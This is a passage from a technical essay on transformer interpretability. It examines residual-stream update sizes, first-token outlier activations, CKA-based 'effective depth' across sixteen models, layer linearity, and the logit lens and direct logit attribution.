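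Accumulation alone would not produce this profile. Under the square-root baseline, relative size falls more than sixfold between layers 1 and 40, then by only 30% between layers 40 and 80. In Llama, relative size is roughly level across the first half of the layers, so the updates there must grow about as fast as the stream. In the second half, they grow more slowly than the stream. Csordás and colleagues suggest that weight decay discourages late layers from learning the large weights they would need to maintain their relative size. That could explain a gradual decline, but it is less clear why the effect would start so abruptly halfway through the model.

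The cosine changes at the same place. It is near zero at the first layer, which Csordás and colleagues take as a sign that this layer mainly brings in context from neighbouring tokens. It is then mostly positive for a while and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turns positive around the middle, which is usually interpreted as the model going from overwriting its state to reinforcing it.

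Llama 3.1 8B and 405B showed a similar drop. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, the later layers' contributions fell less than in Llama, particularly in the 14B model. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers contributed less than the late ones. The cosine profiles were broadly consistent across all the Llama and Qwen models. The change of sign is therefore a more general finding than the much smaller contribution of the second half of the layers, which was seen mainly in Llama.

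All of these measurements use maths problems, and ten examples is a small sample. A sharp change at the same depth in several models is unlikely to be sampling noise, but the change could look different on other kinds of text.

### Absolute and relative size

A model's late layers can appear to do more or less depending on whether one divides their updates by the length of the stream. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) ran 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text through Llama 3.1 8B and measured the "velocity" of the stream at the last token from one sublayer to the next. It was fairly constant in the early layers, then increased, most steeply in the final third. Csordás and colleagues, however, found that the second half of the same model changes the stream much less than the first.

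The two results come from different text and token positions, but they need not conflict. If an update grows from 1 to 2 while the stream grows from 5 to 20, its absolute size doubles but its size relative to the stream falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Fernando and Guitchounts' data suggest something like this, since the state moved further at each step with depth, but the cosine similarity between successive states also rose, which means the state changed direction less.

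They describe the pattern as accelerating "representational change". Relative size is the better measure here, because each sublayer responds mainly to the direction of the stream, and absolute length also depends on the arbitrary scale of the embedding and output matrices. But absolute lengths still help explain a profile's shape, because the ratio alone doesn't show whether a fall in relative size comes from shorter updates or a longer stream.

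### First-token outliers

At a few positions, usually including the first, the stream can be hundreds of times longer than elsewhere. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, traced this to a few very large coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. These large values occurred in only two of the 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared suddenly at layer 2, stayed nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrank.

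Shi and colleagues found the same sudden onset in other models. In Qwen3-4B, the seventh layer's MLP alone produces the spike at the first token. The state at this position then keeps almost the same length and direction through the middle layers, regardless of the text. A layer profile of this token would show one very large update followed by many negligible ones. Near the top, where the spike disappears, the update would have a relative size close to 1 and a cosine close to −1.

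Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared the length of the stream at the first position with its length elsewhere in 16 models. The peak ratios varied enormously:

| Model | Peak first-token ratio |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 310 |
| Mistral 7B | 203 |
| Pythia (70M to 1.4B) | 10 to 42 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 (0.8B to 27B) | 3.4 to 5.7 |
| OLMo 2 (1B to 13B) | 1.5 to 2.7 |

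In a model like Llama, one such token can dominate an average. For example, a prompt might have 100 tokens, of which 99 have a stream of length 1 and receive an update of length 0.2, while the first token has a stream of length 310 and receives no update. Computing the relative size for each token and then averaging gives 0.198. Dividing the average update length by the average stream length gives 0.048. The first token alone makes the second result about a quarter of the first.

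Averaging the ratios has a different problem, which occurs at the layer where the spike appears. If the first token's stream jumps from 1 to 310 in a 100-token prompt, the mean relative size is about 3.3, even though the other tokens still have 0.2. Csordás and colleagues average ratios, and cut off their plots for Llama 3.1 8B and 405B at 1.5 to keep them readable. A single first token could push an early layer past that limit. The first token could not explain the rise they saw in the last layers, because a token whose spike disappears has a relative size of about 1 and would add only 0.01 to the mean. Taking the median across tokens would avoid both problems.

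Leaving out the first position, a common remedy, doesn't always remove the outlier. *House of Cards* (2024) examined Mistral 7B with and without the special token that normally marks the start of a text.

Without the marker, the outlier was at the first full stop. When the marker was at the start, the outlier moved there and the full stop became ordinary. When the marker was later in the text, both positions were outliers. Because the outlier's position varies, it is safer to exclude tokens by the length of their residual stream vector than by their position.

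Gahtan and colleagues measure how similar a model's states are across layers, relative to a reference value for orthogonal updates. Scaling every token's state to the same length before averaging can change this measure considerably. Llama 3.1 8B went from 24% below the reference to 41% below, and Gemma 3 12B went from 17% above to 34% below. OLMo 2 7B, which has almost no first-token spike, stayed at 41% below.

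### What an average over tokens hides

Even without outliers, a mean can hide differences between layers. A layer with a relative update size of 0.05 on 95% of tokens and 1 on the other 5% has a mean of about 0.1, the same as a layer with an update size of 0.1 on every token. The layer with uneven updates may be doing something specialised and important, such as recalling a fact when a particular name comes up. Plotting the spread across tokens as well as the mean would show the difference.

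Large coordinates cause a related problem within a single state. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that massive activations can dominate the length of the stream while contributing little to its variation, because they stay roughly constant across inputs. Suppose the stream is (100, 1, 0), with the 100 the same for every text, and a layer adds (0, −1, 1). The layer has replaced everything in the state that depended on the text, but it seems to have done almost nothing because the update's relative size is 0.014 and its cosine with the stream is about −0.007. A later sublayer with a small gain on the first coordinate and large gains on the others would respond strongly to the change.

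### Why a small update can matter more than a large one

An update affects the prediction directly only through the differences it makes between logits. If w_A and w_B are the rows of the unembedding matrix for tokens A and B, and we ignore the final normalisation, an update u changes B's lead over A by

```
(w_B - w_A) · u
```

In the toy model, this is the second coordinate of u minus the first. B's logit starts 1 below the other, and layer 1 makes them equal. Layer 2 raises both logits equally, so the probabilities stay at 50% each, even though its update is longer than layer 3's, both in absolute terms and relative to the stream. Layer 3 makes the smallest update in the model, but it puts B's logit 0.5 above the other, which raises B's probability to 62% and decides the prediction.

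Layer 2 would still have an indirect effect in a model with normalisation. It lengthens the stream without turning it, so later layers' updates turn the stream less. Without layer 2, the same update from layer 3 would turn the stream by 18 degrees instead of 11.

A very large update can also carry almost no information about the text, as massive activations show. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations of Llama 2 7B, at most four numbers per text, to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead replaced the same numbers with fixed constants, their averages over other texts, performance was practically unchanged.

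When Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping one in the first half, even though the later layers make much smaller relative updates.

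## Measuring how similar the states at different layers are

Forty small updates can add up to a large change or largely cancel out. Researchers find out which by comparing whole states instead of single updates, either between neighbouring layers or across the full stack.

The simplest comparison is the cosine similarity between h_l and h_m for the same token. But if the layers in between rotated every state by 90 degrees in the same way, the cosine would be zero, even though the states for different texts would be just as similar to one another as before. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that ignores such rotations.

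### Centred kernel alignment

To compute CKA, one runs n texts through the model and records one vector per text at each layer. The vectors from layer l, with d coordinates each, become the rows of a matrix H_l, and one subtracts the mean from each column. Multiplying H_l by its own transpose then gives an n × n table of dot products, which holds the similarity of every text to every other text at that layer. CKA is the cosine similarity between two of these tables, reading each as one long vector. It simplifies to

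```
CKA(l, m) = |H_l^T H_m|^2 / ( |H_l^T H_l| |H_m^T H_m| )
```

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if the texts have the same relations to each other at both layers, and 0 if the two sets of states are uncorrelated.

CKA does not change when the states are rotated, uniformly rescaled, or all shifted by the same vector, but it does change when a layer stretches some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because a measure that stays the same under every invertible linear map gives the same value for practically any pair of layers when the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are texts.

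The drawback is that high-variance directions dominate the result. Suppose a state contains one feature with variance 100 and another with variance 1, and a layer replaces the smaller feature with a new, unrelated one of the same size. CKA between the states before and after is 100² / (100² + 1²), or 0.9999. By contrast, *Geometric Stability* (2026) shows that deleting only the largest component lowers CKA from 1 to 0.27 in synthetic data whose components shrink according to a power law.

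CKA also needs many texts. With n texts and d coordinates, its value for unrelated random states whose coordinates all vary equally is about d/(n + d) instead of zero, so 200 texts and 4,096 coordinates would give about 0.95. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that a bias-corrected version largely removes this false similarity, and noted that one published method for tracing copied models relies on 200 samples.

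### One score for the whole stack

Gahtan and colleagues combine the CKA values of all pairs of layers into a score that they call effective depth. (It has nothing to do with the three definitions that Hu and colleagues gave the same name.) They first average the CKA of all layers that are k apart, then take a weighted sum over k:

```
rho(k) = average of CKA(l, l+k) over l = 1, ..., L-k
effective depth = L / ( 1 + 2 * sum over k = 1, ..., L-1 of (1 - k/L) rho(k) )
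```

The formula comes from statistics, where it estimates how many independent observations a correlated sequence is equivalent to. Since L − k pairs of layers are k apart, the effective depth equals 1 divided by the mean CKA over all L² ordered pairs, including each layer paired with itself. If all states are equivalent, the mean and the effective depth are both 1. If every two different layers have a CKA of 0, only the L self-pairs contribute, so the mean is 1/L and the effective depth is L.

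A real residual stream can't get close to L, because each state contains all the earlier updates. Gahtan and colleagues therefore work out a reference value for updates that have nothing to do with each other. Leave out the embedding, and let every update have the same covariance matrix S across texts and no correlation with any other update. The state h_l is then a sum of l uncorrelated updates, with covariance lS. For l below m, the states h_l and h_m have exactly the first l updates in common, so the covariance between them is also lS. This gives

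```
CKA(l, m) = |lS|^2 / ( |lS| |mS| ) = l / m
```

The similarity of two layers is thus the smaller layer number divided by the larger. For a given layer m, the similarities to all lower layers add up to (1 + 2 + ... + (m − 1))/m, which is (m − 1)/2. Counting each pair twice and each layer once with itself,

```
sum of CKA over all pairs = L + sum over m of (m - 1) = L(L+1)/2
effective depth = L^2 / ( L(L+1)/2 ) = 2L / (L+1)
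```

The reference effective depth is below 2 for any number of layers. With 32 layers it is 64/33, or about 1.94, so a 32-layer model that falls 24% below it has an effective depth of about 1.47.

A model can have an effective depth below 2 even when all its layers contribute. In the reference stack, every layer adds something new and all layers add the same amount, but the effective depth is 1.94, and with 1,000 layers it would be 1.998. The score is low because each state contains everything in the previous one plus one more update, so h_21 is very similar to h_20. Llama 3.1 8B has an effective depth of 1.47, but when Gahtan and colleagues skipped the eight layers that change the direction of its state the least, perplexity rose from 4.6 to 56.

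The score also can't distinguish gradual from sudden change. A 32-layer model's states could be equivalent up to layer 16, change completely at layer 17 and then stay equivalent from there to the last layer. Half of all pairs would have a CKA of 1 and the other half 0, so the effective depth would be 2, almost the same as for the reference stack with its 32 equal steps. Maps of CKA for every pair of layers show the difference, which an average over pairs hides. In the maps in *CAST* (2025), the layers form three blocks with clear boundaries.

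Some stacks score below the reference even though their updates are more diverse than those in the reference, which Gahtan and colleagues describe as the case of maximally diverse updates. The reference's updates share a covariance matrix, which means that all layers write to the same directions to the same extent. If each layer wrote to its own separate set of dimensions, the size of the covariance would grow with √l, CKA would be √(l/m), and a 32-layer stack would have an effective depth of 1.46. That is 25% below the reference and close to the score of Llama 3.1 8B. A score below the reference therefore doesn't by itself show that updates repeat each other.

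### Effective depth in sixteen models

Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen models, each on 10,000 passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For each passage, they averaged the states of all tokens into one vector per layer. There were more passages than coordinates in each vector for every model, and a bias-corrected CKA gave nearly the same scores on a second set of texts.

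| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Compared with 2L/(L+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (0.8B to 27B) | 24 to 64 | 1.08 to 1.34 | 31.8 to 43.9% below |
| OLMo 2 (1B to 13B) | 16 to 40 | 1.12 to 1.18 | 39.7 to 40.6% below |
| Pythia (70M to 1.4B) | 6 to 24 | 1.23 to 1.46 | 22.7 to 28.2% below |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 24.1% below |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1.54 | 20.8% below |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 2.30 | 17.6% above |

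Models of the same family mostly have similar values, whatever their size. Fifteen of the sixteen models are below the reference. The exception is Gemma 3 12B, apparently because its first-token states are long. Scaling all tokens to the same length puts all sixteen models below the reference, and so does removing the largest principal component from each layer. Gemma 3 12B is 31% below after that removal, and 42% below when only the second token of each passage is used.

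Gemma 3 27B is also above the reference, by 8%, when measured without these controls, so the anomaly is not unique to the 12B model. An untrained Gemma 3 4B was 44% below the reference, while the trained model was 2% below, which suggests that the anomaly develops during training. Gahtan and colleagues could not reproduce it by briefly training a much smaller Gemma.

To explain the gap in the other models, Gahtan and colleagues replaced the idealised assumptions with measured values, starting with the sizes of the updates. Using the measured sizes generally raises the reference, from 1.94 to about 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 1.96 to about 4.5 for Gemma 3 12B, because updates that grow with depth dilute what is already in the stream. All sixteen models, including Gemma, are 17 to 77% below these new references. Including the embedding made little difference.

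When they also included the measured similarity between updates, the reference dropped below the actual score of every model. For Llama, the reference was about 1.06, while the measured score in that run was 1.48. Correlated updates are therefore more than enough to explain the gap. The reference may have dropped too far because CKA ignores rotations, so it can rate two layers' updates as similar even when they point in different directions and don't reinforce each other.

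The updates of neighbouring layers are clearly correlated. Their average CKA was between 0.60 and 0.85 in the six models for which Gahtan and colleagues report it. This fits the view that layers refine a shared answer, but CKA could also be this high if neighbouring layers did different things with the same few large features.

### Training and the residual connection

The gap does not necessarily mean that training leaves models with redundant layers. Llama 3.1 8B with random weights has an effective depth of only 1.11, which is 43% below the reference, so training moved its states further apart. In Qwen3.5 0.8B, training did the opposite, lowering effective depth from 1.44 to 1.08.

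Training checkpoints show a similar split. OLMo 2 13B stayed 40 to 43% below the reference from initialisation to 5 trillion tokens, and OLMo 2 1B was already about 40% below after 21 billion. Pythia 1.4B moved from 44% below at 2 billion tokens to 26% below at 300 billion. Gahtan and colleagues don't attribute this difference to any particular design choice.

They also tested whether the residual connection keeps states similar. In a 12-layer model that predicts Shakespeare's text character by character, they multiplied the residual stream by a factor γ before adding each sublayer's output. Setting γ = 1 gives the normal model.

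| γ | Effective depth | CKA of neighbouring layers | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 3.46 (best 1.56) |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.76 |
| 0.50 | 1.49 | 0.84 | 3.35 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.52 | 3.35 |

The normal model learned well and then overfitted, so its final loss is high. The two models with the most distinct states never learned much, since a loss of 3.35 is what a model gets by learning only character frequencies. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that the residual connection helps cause the similarity, and that weakening it enough to noticeably reduce the similarity breaks training.

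The causal claim has some support, because the difference in effective depth was already there at initialisation, so a failure to learn can't explain it. The result at γ = 0.75 complicates the claim. Each layer applies the factor twice, so by the top layer the embedding has been scaled by 0.75^24, to about a thousandth of its original size. Yet the score hardly changed, so the layers must have kept the states similar in some way other than carrying them forward.

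### Near-linear maps between neighbouring layers

High similarity between neighbouring layers had earlier led to a bolder claim. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked how well a single matrix A, the same for all tokens, can turn the states of one layer into those of the next. With H_(l-1) and H_l now holding one centred row per token, their score is

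```
linearity(state) = 1 - min over A of |H_(l-1) A - H_l|^2 / |H_l|^2
```

It was about 0.99 in decoder models including GPT-2, Llama and OPT, an older family from Meta.

A score of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds. If each update is a tenth as long as the state and completely unpredictable, one can simply choose the identity matrix for A. The error is then 0.01/1.01 and the score is 0.99. To remove this effect, one predicts the update U = H_l − H_(l-1) and divides the error by the size of U instead. Adding the identity to a matrix that predicts the update gives one that predicts the state, so the two scores are related exactly:

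```
1 - linearity(state) = ( |U|^2 / |H_l|^2 ) * ( 1 - linearity(update) )
```

Razzhigaev and colleagues recognised the problem. They found that linearity dropped considerably once they subtracted the earlier state, and partly attributed the near-perfect scores to the small size of the updates. The correction also requires dividing by the size of the update. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) gives the corrected formula without this division, and in that form it always equals the original score. The paper also uses only 1,563 text tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, so few that a linear map could fit even random noise perfectly.

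Another experiment by Razzhigaev and colleagues suggests that neighbouring layers can have similar states without being idle. They trained a 650-million-parameter model with an extra loss term that rewards high cosine similarity between the states of neighbouring layers. Its layers became less linear, and its average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They suggest that the layers' processing becomes more nonlinear to compensate for the more similar states.

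Later measurements of the updates alone vary widely. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that a linear map explains about 95% of the update at every layer of the smallest GPT-2. In Mistral 7B, the share was 17% at layer 1, 58% at layer 16 and 93% at layer 32. The middle figures deserve some caution because Salfati fitted 4,096 input coordinates to 8,192 tokens. Without Salfati's penalty on large weights, such a fit would explain about half the variance of pure noise.

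In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) tested the MLPs separately and scored the fit on held-out text. In the smallest GPT-2, the explained share was 99.6% at layer 3 but only 22% at layer 9. Pythia 160M, which has the same size and activation function, had a quite different profile, with 45% at layer 2 and 99% at layer 12. Whipp's figures make it hard to call GPT-2's layers linear, though they don't directly contradict Salfati's 95%, which also covers attention and counts the constant part of an update as explained.

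Even a good linear fit holds only for the inputs that the layer normally receives. When Salfati replaced the last layer of Mistral 7B with a linear map, the model's perplexity rose by 1.71. When Salfati replaced five layers one after another, the quality of the fit fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151, because each replacement changed the inputs of the layers above it.

### Changes that CKA misses

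CKA gives most weight to high-variance directions, so it can miss the loss of information that a model needs. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed this on BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. They deleted the principal components of its last layer, starting with the smallest, until the CKA difference from the original layer was bigger than the difference between two BERTs with different random initialisations. They had to delete 97% of the components, by which point the accuracy of a simple classifier that reads a sentence's sentiment from the state had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. An older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, finds the rotation that best aligns two sets of states and measures the remaining difference. By the same test, it detected the change somewhat earlier,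 after 85% of the components had been deleted.

CKA can also be low even when little has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that when there are many texts, moving a single text's state far enough in one direction brings CKA close to zero. Movement in that direction may have no effect on the next layer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result in language models trained with a penalty on CKA. The similarity of their states fell as intended, but the gradients of the prediction loss remained as similar as before, which is evidence that the training lowered CKA without really changing the predictions.

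CKA is designed to ignore rotations. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that a high CKA doesn't establish that one layer is an identity map of another. Rotations can change a model's predictions because the unembedding reads fixed directions. In the toy model, the state (2, 0) gives token A a probability of 88%, and rotating it by 90 degrees to (0, 2) gives token B that probability instead. If a layer rotated the states of all texts this way, every prediction would change, but CKA would still be 1. A model with untied embeddings could in principle make much of its move from the input to the output embedding space by rotation, without affecting its CKA values.

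## Reading predictions at intermediate layers with the logit lens

Unlike CKA, the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*, measures only the part of a state that the unembedding can read. (A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT had used nearly the same technique a few months earlier.) It decodes every intermediate state as if it were the final one:

```
for l = 0, 1, ..., L:
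    logits_l = W_U Norm(h_l)
    p_l = softmax(logits_l)
```

Norm is the model's own final normalisation, so the method needs no training and only one run of the model. At layer L it gives the model's real output. At any lower layer it leaves out the updates still to come:

```
real output:  W_U Norm( h_l + u_(l+1) + ... + u_L )
logit lens:   W_U Norm( h_l )
```

*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the logit lens output as the model's prediction "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream". That assumption is false at every layer but the last, though this matters little if the remaining updates barely change the differences between logits. Otherwise, the lens shows the output of a shortened model that was not itself trained.

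*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that updates to the residual stream are additive, which is a weaker property than the linearity researchers sometimes cite to defend the lens. Each update is a nonlinear function of the state below it, so the final state is a sum but not a linear function of h_l.

Implementations also differ in how they normalise the state. Nostalgebraist left out the learned gains of the final normalisation, and the formula in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) has no normalisation. Dividing a state by its length changes the probabilities but not how the tokens rank, while applying the gains can change both. Curves from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both use the same normalisation.

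### When a prediction counts as settled

The simplest measurement is the most probable token at each layer. It is easy to read but can miss a token that is a close second for twenty layers. Nostalgebraist therefore also plotted the rank of the model's final top token at each layer. Since that token may be incorrect, its rank measures convergence to the model's own answer rather than accuracy.

KL(p_L || p_l) compares the full distributions and is large when layer l gives very little probability to tokens that are probable in the final output. Csordás and colleagues also measure the top-five overlap, the share of the five most probable tokens in the final output that are also in the top five at layer l.

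These are the lens readings for the toy model:

| Layer | Probability of A | Probability of B | Top token | KL from final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 73% | 27% | A | 0.27 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | tie | 0.03 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | tie | 0.03 |
| 3 | 38% | 62% | B | 0 |

Layer 1 removes almost nine tenths of the KL divergence, but B overtakes A only at layer 3, which makes the smallest update. The two measures can disagree because KL divergence falls as misplaced confidence in A falls, while the top token depends only on which logit is larger.

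One can summarize each model with a single number, the layer at which its prediction settles, for instance the first layer after which the top token no longer changes. The result depends on the criterion and on the text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that the decoded distributions of five Pythia models converge at relative depths between 0.61 and 0.90. Rare tokens converged later than common ones in every model, by 0.4 layers in the smallest and by 7 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text consists mostly of common tokens, so an average over it will make convergence look earlier than it is for rare tokens.

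The settling point can also differ considerably between models on the same data. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measured how often the model's final top token was among the lens's top three. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes speech as well as text, the rate was 40% in the middle layers and rose towards 100% from layer 21. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero until layer 19 and then rose steeply.

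### Smooth convergence and late copying in GPT-2

Nostalgebraist's main example was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, run through the 48-layer GPT-2. The very early layers sometimes decoded to nonsense. The next layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and later layers gave better ones. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", an early guess continued the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers corrected this to "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the guess was "million" before the final prediction of a comma, but the correct word was "billion". By the middle layers, the final top token usually ranked high, even if the order of the leading candidates still changed.

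In GPT-2, hidden states after the embedding almost never decoded to the input token. By KL divergence, the state after the first layer was already closer to the final output, 47 layers later, than to the input. Later layers moved smoothly toward that output. Nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 immediately converts its input into a prediction and then refines it.

The later correction to the post, that KL divergence is not a distance, weakens the first half of this conclusion. KL divergence from the output was far above 30 at the embedding, whereas KL divergence from the input never reached 30. The tied matrices explain much of the high value at the embedding. They make the embedding decode to a distribution with nearly all its probability on the input token, so the tokens that are likely in the final output get almost none, and KL(p_L || p_0) becomes very large. The first layer can remove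 this extreme confidence without changing the state much.

One commenter was not surprised by a fast change at the first layer, because a guess made from the embedding can use only a single token, and that layer is the first to add context.

We would expect the smooth part if every layer nudges the prediction towards lower loss, as Jastrzębski and colleagues had found in image classifiers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated that test on Pythia 6.9B in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. At every layer, the update pointed in a loss-lowering direction at least 95% of the time. Its cosine similarity with the gradient never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, which is still far more than chance would produce, since the states of a whole sequence together have over eight million dimensions. A cosine of 0.05 means that only 0.25% of the update's squared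 length lies along the gradient. Most of what a layer writes must therefore either do something else or lower the loss in ways that a first-order measure misses.

Some predictions formed abruptly rather than gradually. In nostalgebraist's passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" ranked poorly until the last few layers and then jumped to the top. In a text that repeated itself exactly many times, the repetition also became visible only in the upper half of the network.

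The lower layers may still have contributed to the copy. The lens reads one position at a time, and the information can stay at the position where "plasma" first occurred until an attention sublayer moves it to the later position. The input token at that first position did keep an unusually high rank through the layers. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that the pieces of the name "GPT" were not preserved in the same way.

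### English in the middle of Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens to test whether Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, passes through English when it works in other languages. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could read the probabilities of both words at every layer. They ran 353 such prompts on models with 32, 40 and 80 layers.

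All three models showed the same sequence. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply. It then declined while that of the Chinese word rose, slowly at first and then steeply in the last five layers. The pattern was the same when the models had to fill in a missing word, and also for French, German and Russian. Mistral 7B's behavior was consistent with it too. The exception was a task of repeating a Chinese word, where the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

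For the 80-layer model, Wendler and colleagues combined these readings with two other measures. Entropy is the uncertainty of the decoded distribution, with a maximum of about 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,000. "Token energy" measures how well a state lines up with the rows of the unembedding matrix, relative to how well those rows line up with each other:

```
energy(h)^2 = (mean squared cosine between h and the rows of W_U)
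              / (mean squared cosine between pairs of rows of W_U)
```

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41 to 70 | 1 to 2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71 to 80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

The first forty layers must work out that the prompt is a list of translations and which word comes next, since the right concept appears as soon as the distribution sharpens. The logit lens shows almost none of this work, because its predictions at those layers have an entropy of 14 bits, which is close to a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary.

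The energy figures suggest why the lens misses that work. Each logit is the dot product of the state with a row of W_U, so a part of the state affects the lens only to the extent that it lines up with those rows. In practice the rows span the whole space, so every direction has some effect, but they occupy some directions much more than others. Low energy in the first seventy layers means that much of the state lies in directions that hardly affect the decoded prediction, though later layers can still use it.

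The low energy in layers 41 to 70 is also why Wendler and colleagues do not claim that Llama 2 translates into English first. They propose that the state in these layers represents a concept, which lies closer to the English word for it than to the Chinese one because of the training data. The lens can output only tokens, so it would output the nearest word whether the state represented a concept or an English word. I would be wary of using lens readings to choose between these two accounts, but the energy measurements suggest that it is too simple to say the model produces an English word as an intermediate result.

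### The second half of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on school maths problems. The KL divergence between the lens predictions and the final output began to fall only near the middle layers. At about the same depth, the overlap between the top five tokens of each began to rise sharply, the relative update size dropped, and the update cosine turned positive. They conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the distribution over the next token.

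The change at the middle is hard to dismiss because these measures agree, but "refines" can describe very different changes. In the translation task, it would include replacing an English word with a Chinese one, which changes the answer completely. KL divergence would also stay high in that task until late layers, because the middle layers give little probability to the most likely word in the final output. Convergence that starts at the middle can also finish much later, as it did in Hu and colleagues' measurements of Qwen2.5-32B.

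The logit lens also can't show whether the later layers depend on each other, because it uses only the hidden states from an ordinary run. Csordás and colleagues claim that the later layers work mostly independently, based on experiments that skip layers. The lens results are consistent with this claim but don't establish it.

### Unreadable layers in GPT-Neo and BLOOM

The logit lens works poorly on some models. Belrose and colleagues could not get interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model from EleutherAI, before layer 21 of 32. In BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and the smallest OPT model, the top token was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. Both models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so if the input token's embedding remains in the residual stream, the lens tends to decode it as that same token.

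The logit lens can be biased towards certain tokens even when its predictions are readable. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predicted distributions at each layer over a large sample of text and compared the result with the model's average final output. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would match. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the KL divergence between them was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the average final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different ability, is 0.0068 bits.

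A bias this large makes it risky to treat the decoded predictions as a belief that changes with new evidence. A rational forecaster's probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction, since anyone who knew the direction could bet against the forecaster and win. Some of the apparent progress from layer to layer must therefore be a decoding error gradually disappearing.

Belrose and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the logit lens's assumption that the remaining layers add nothing to the state. If those layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the unembedding will have adapted to that vector, but the lens leaves it out. A few coordinates also have very high variance at some layers but not others, and the directions in which states vary drift with depth, often changing sharply at the last layer.

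GPT-Neo seems to have an extreme constant offset. A commenter on the forum post *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* found that the model's embedding vectors had an average length of 11.4, while their mean had a length of 11. The mean thus accounts for about 93% of the squared length. Subtracting it lowered the average cosine similarity between embeddings from 0.93 to 0.002. If most of this offset stays in the residual stream until the final layer, it will add nearly the same scores to every logit lens prediction, regardless of the text.

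Nostalgebraist's remedy for GPT-Neo was to keep the last layer and skip only the ones between. With g_L(h) for the update that the last layer produces when its input is h, this gives

```
logits_l = W_U Norm( h_l + g_L(h_l) )
```

The forum post reports that the lens works on GPT-Neo in this form, while Belrose and colleagues call it only partially successful. The improvement from one extra layer suggests that the last layer does much of the conversion into a form that the unembedding can decode.

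A layer can therefore do useful work even when the logit lens output is unreadable. The tuned lens, which adds a trained map for each layer, recovers sensible predictions from the same early GPT-Neo states, so those states already contained the information. States also hold information that never becomes a prediction at their own position, such as information that later positions retrieve through attention. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token, and that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. A readable prediction does not prove that the model uses it, which is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the lens correlational rather than causal.

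### Direct logit attribution

The logit lens decodes everything that has accumulated up to a layer. To find out what one layer contributed, researchers project its update alone, a method called direct logit attribution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, presents it as the way to isolate a single layer or attention head. (Each attention sublayer consists of several heads, which compute their own weights and add their outputs together.)

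Without normalisation, the two methods agree exactly. In the toy model, the embedding contributes −1 to B's lead over A, and the contributions after it are +1, 0 and +0.5. Their running total is the lead that the lens shows at each layer.

Because the final normalisation divides by a value that depends on the whole state, the sublayers' contributions to the logits don't simply add up. The usual solution is to freeze the divisor at its value from the ordinary run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) does this and also subtracts the average logit, since only differences between logits affect the prediction.

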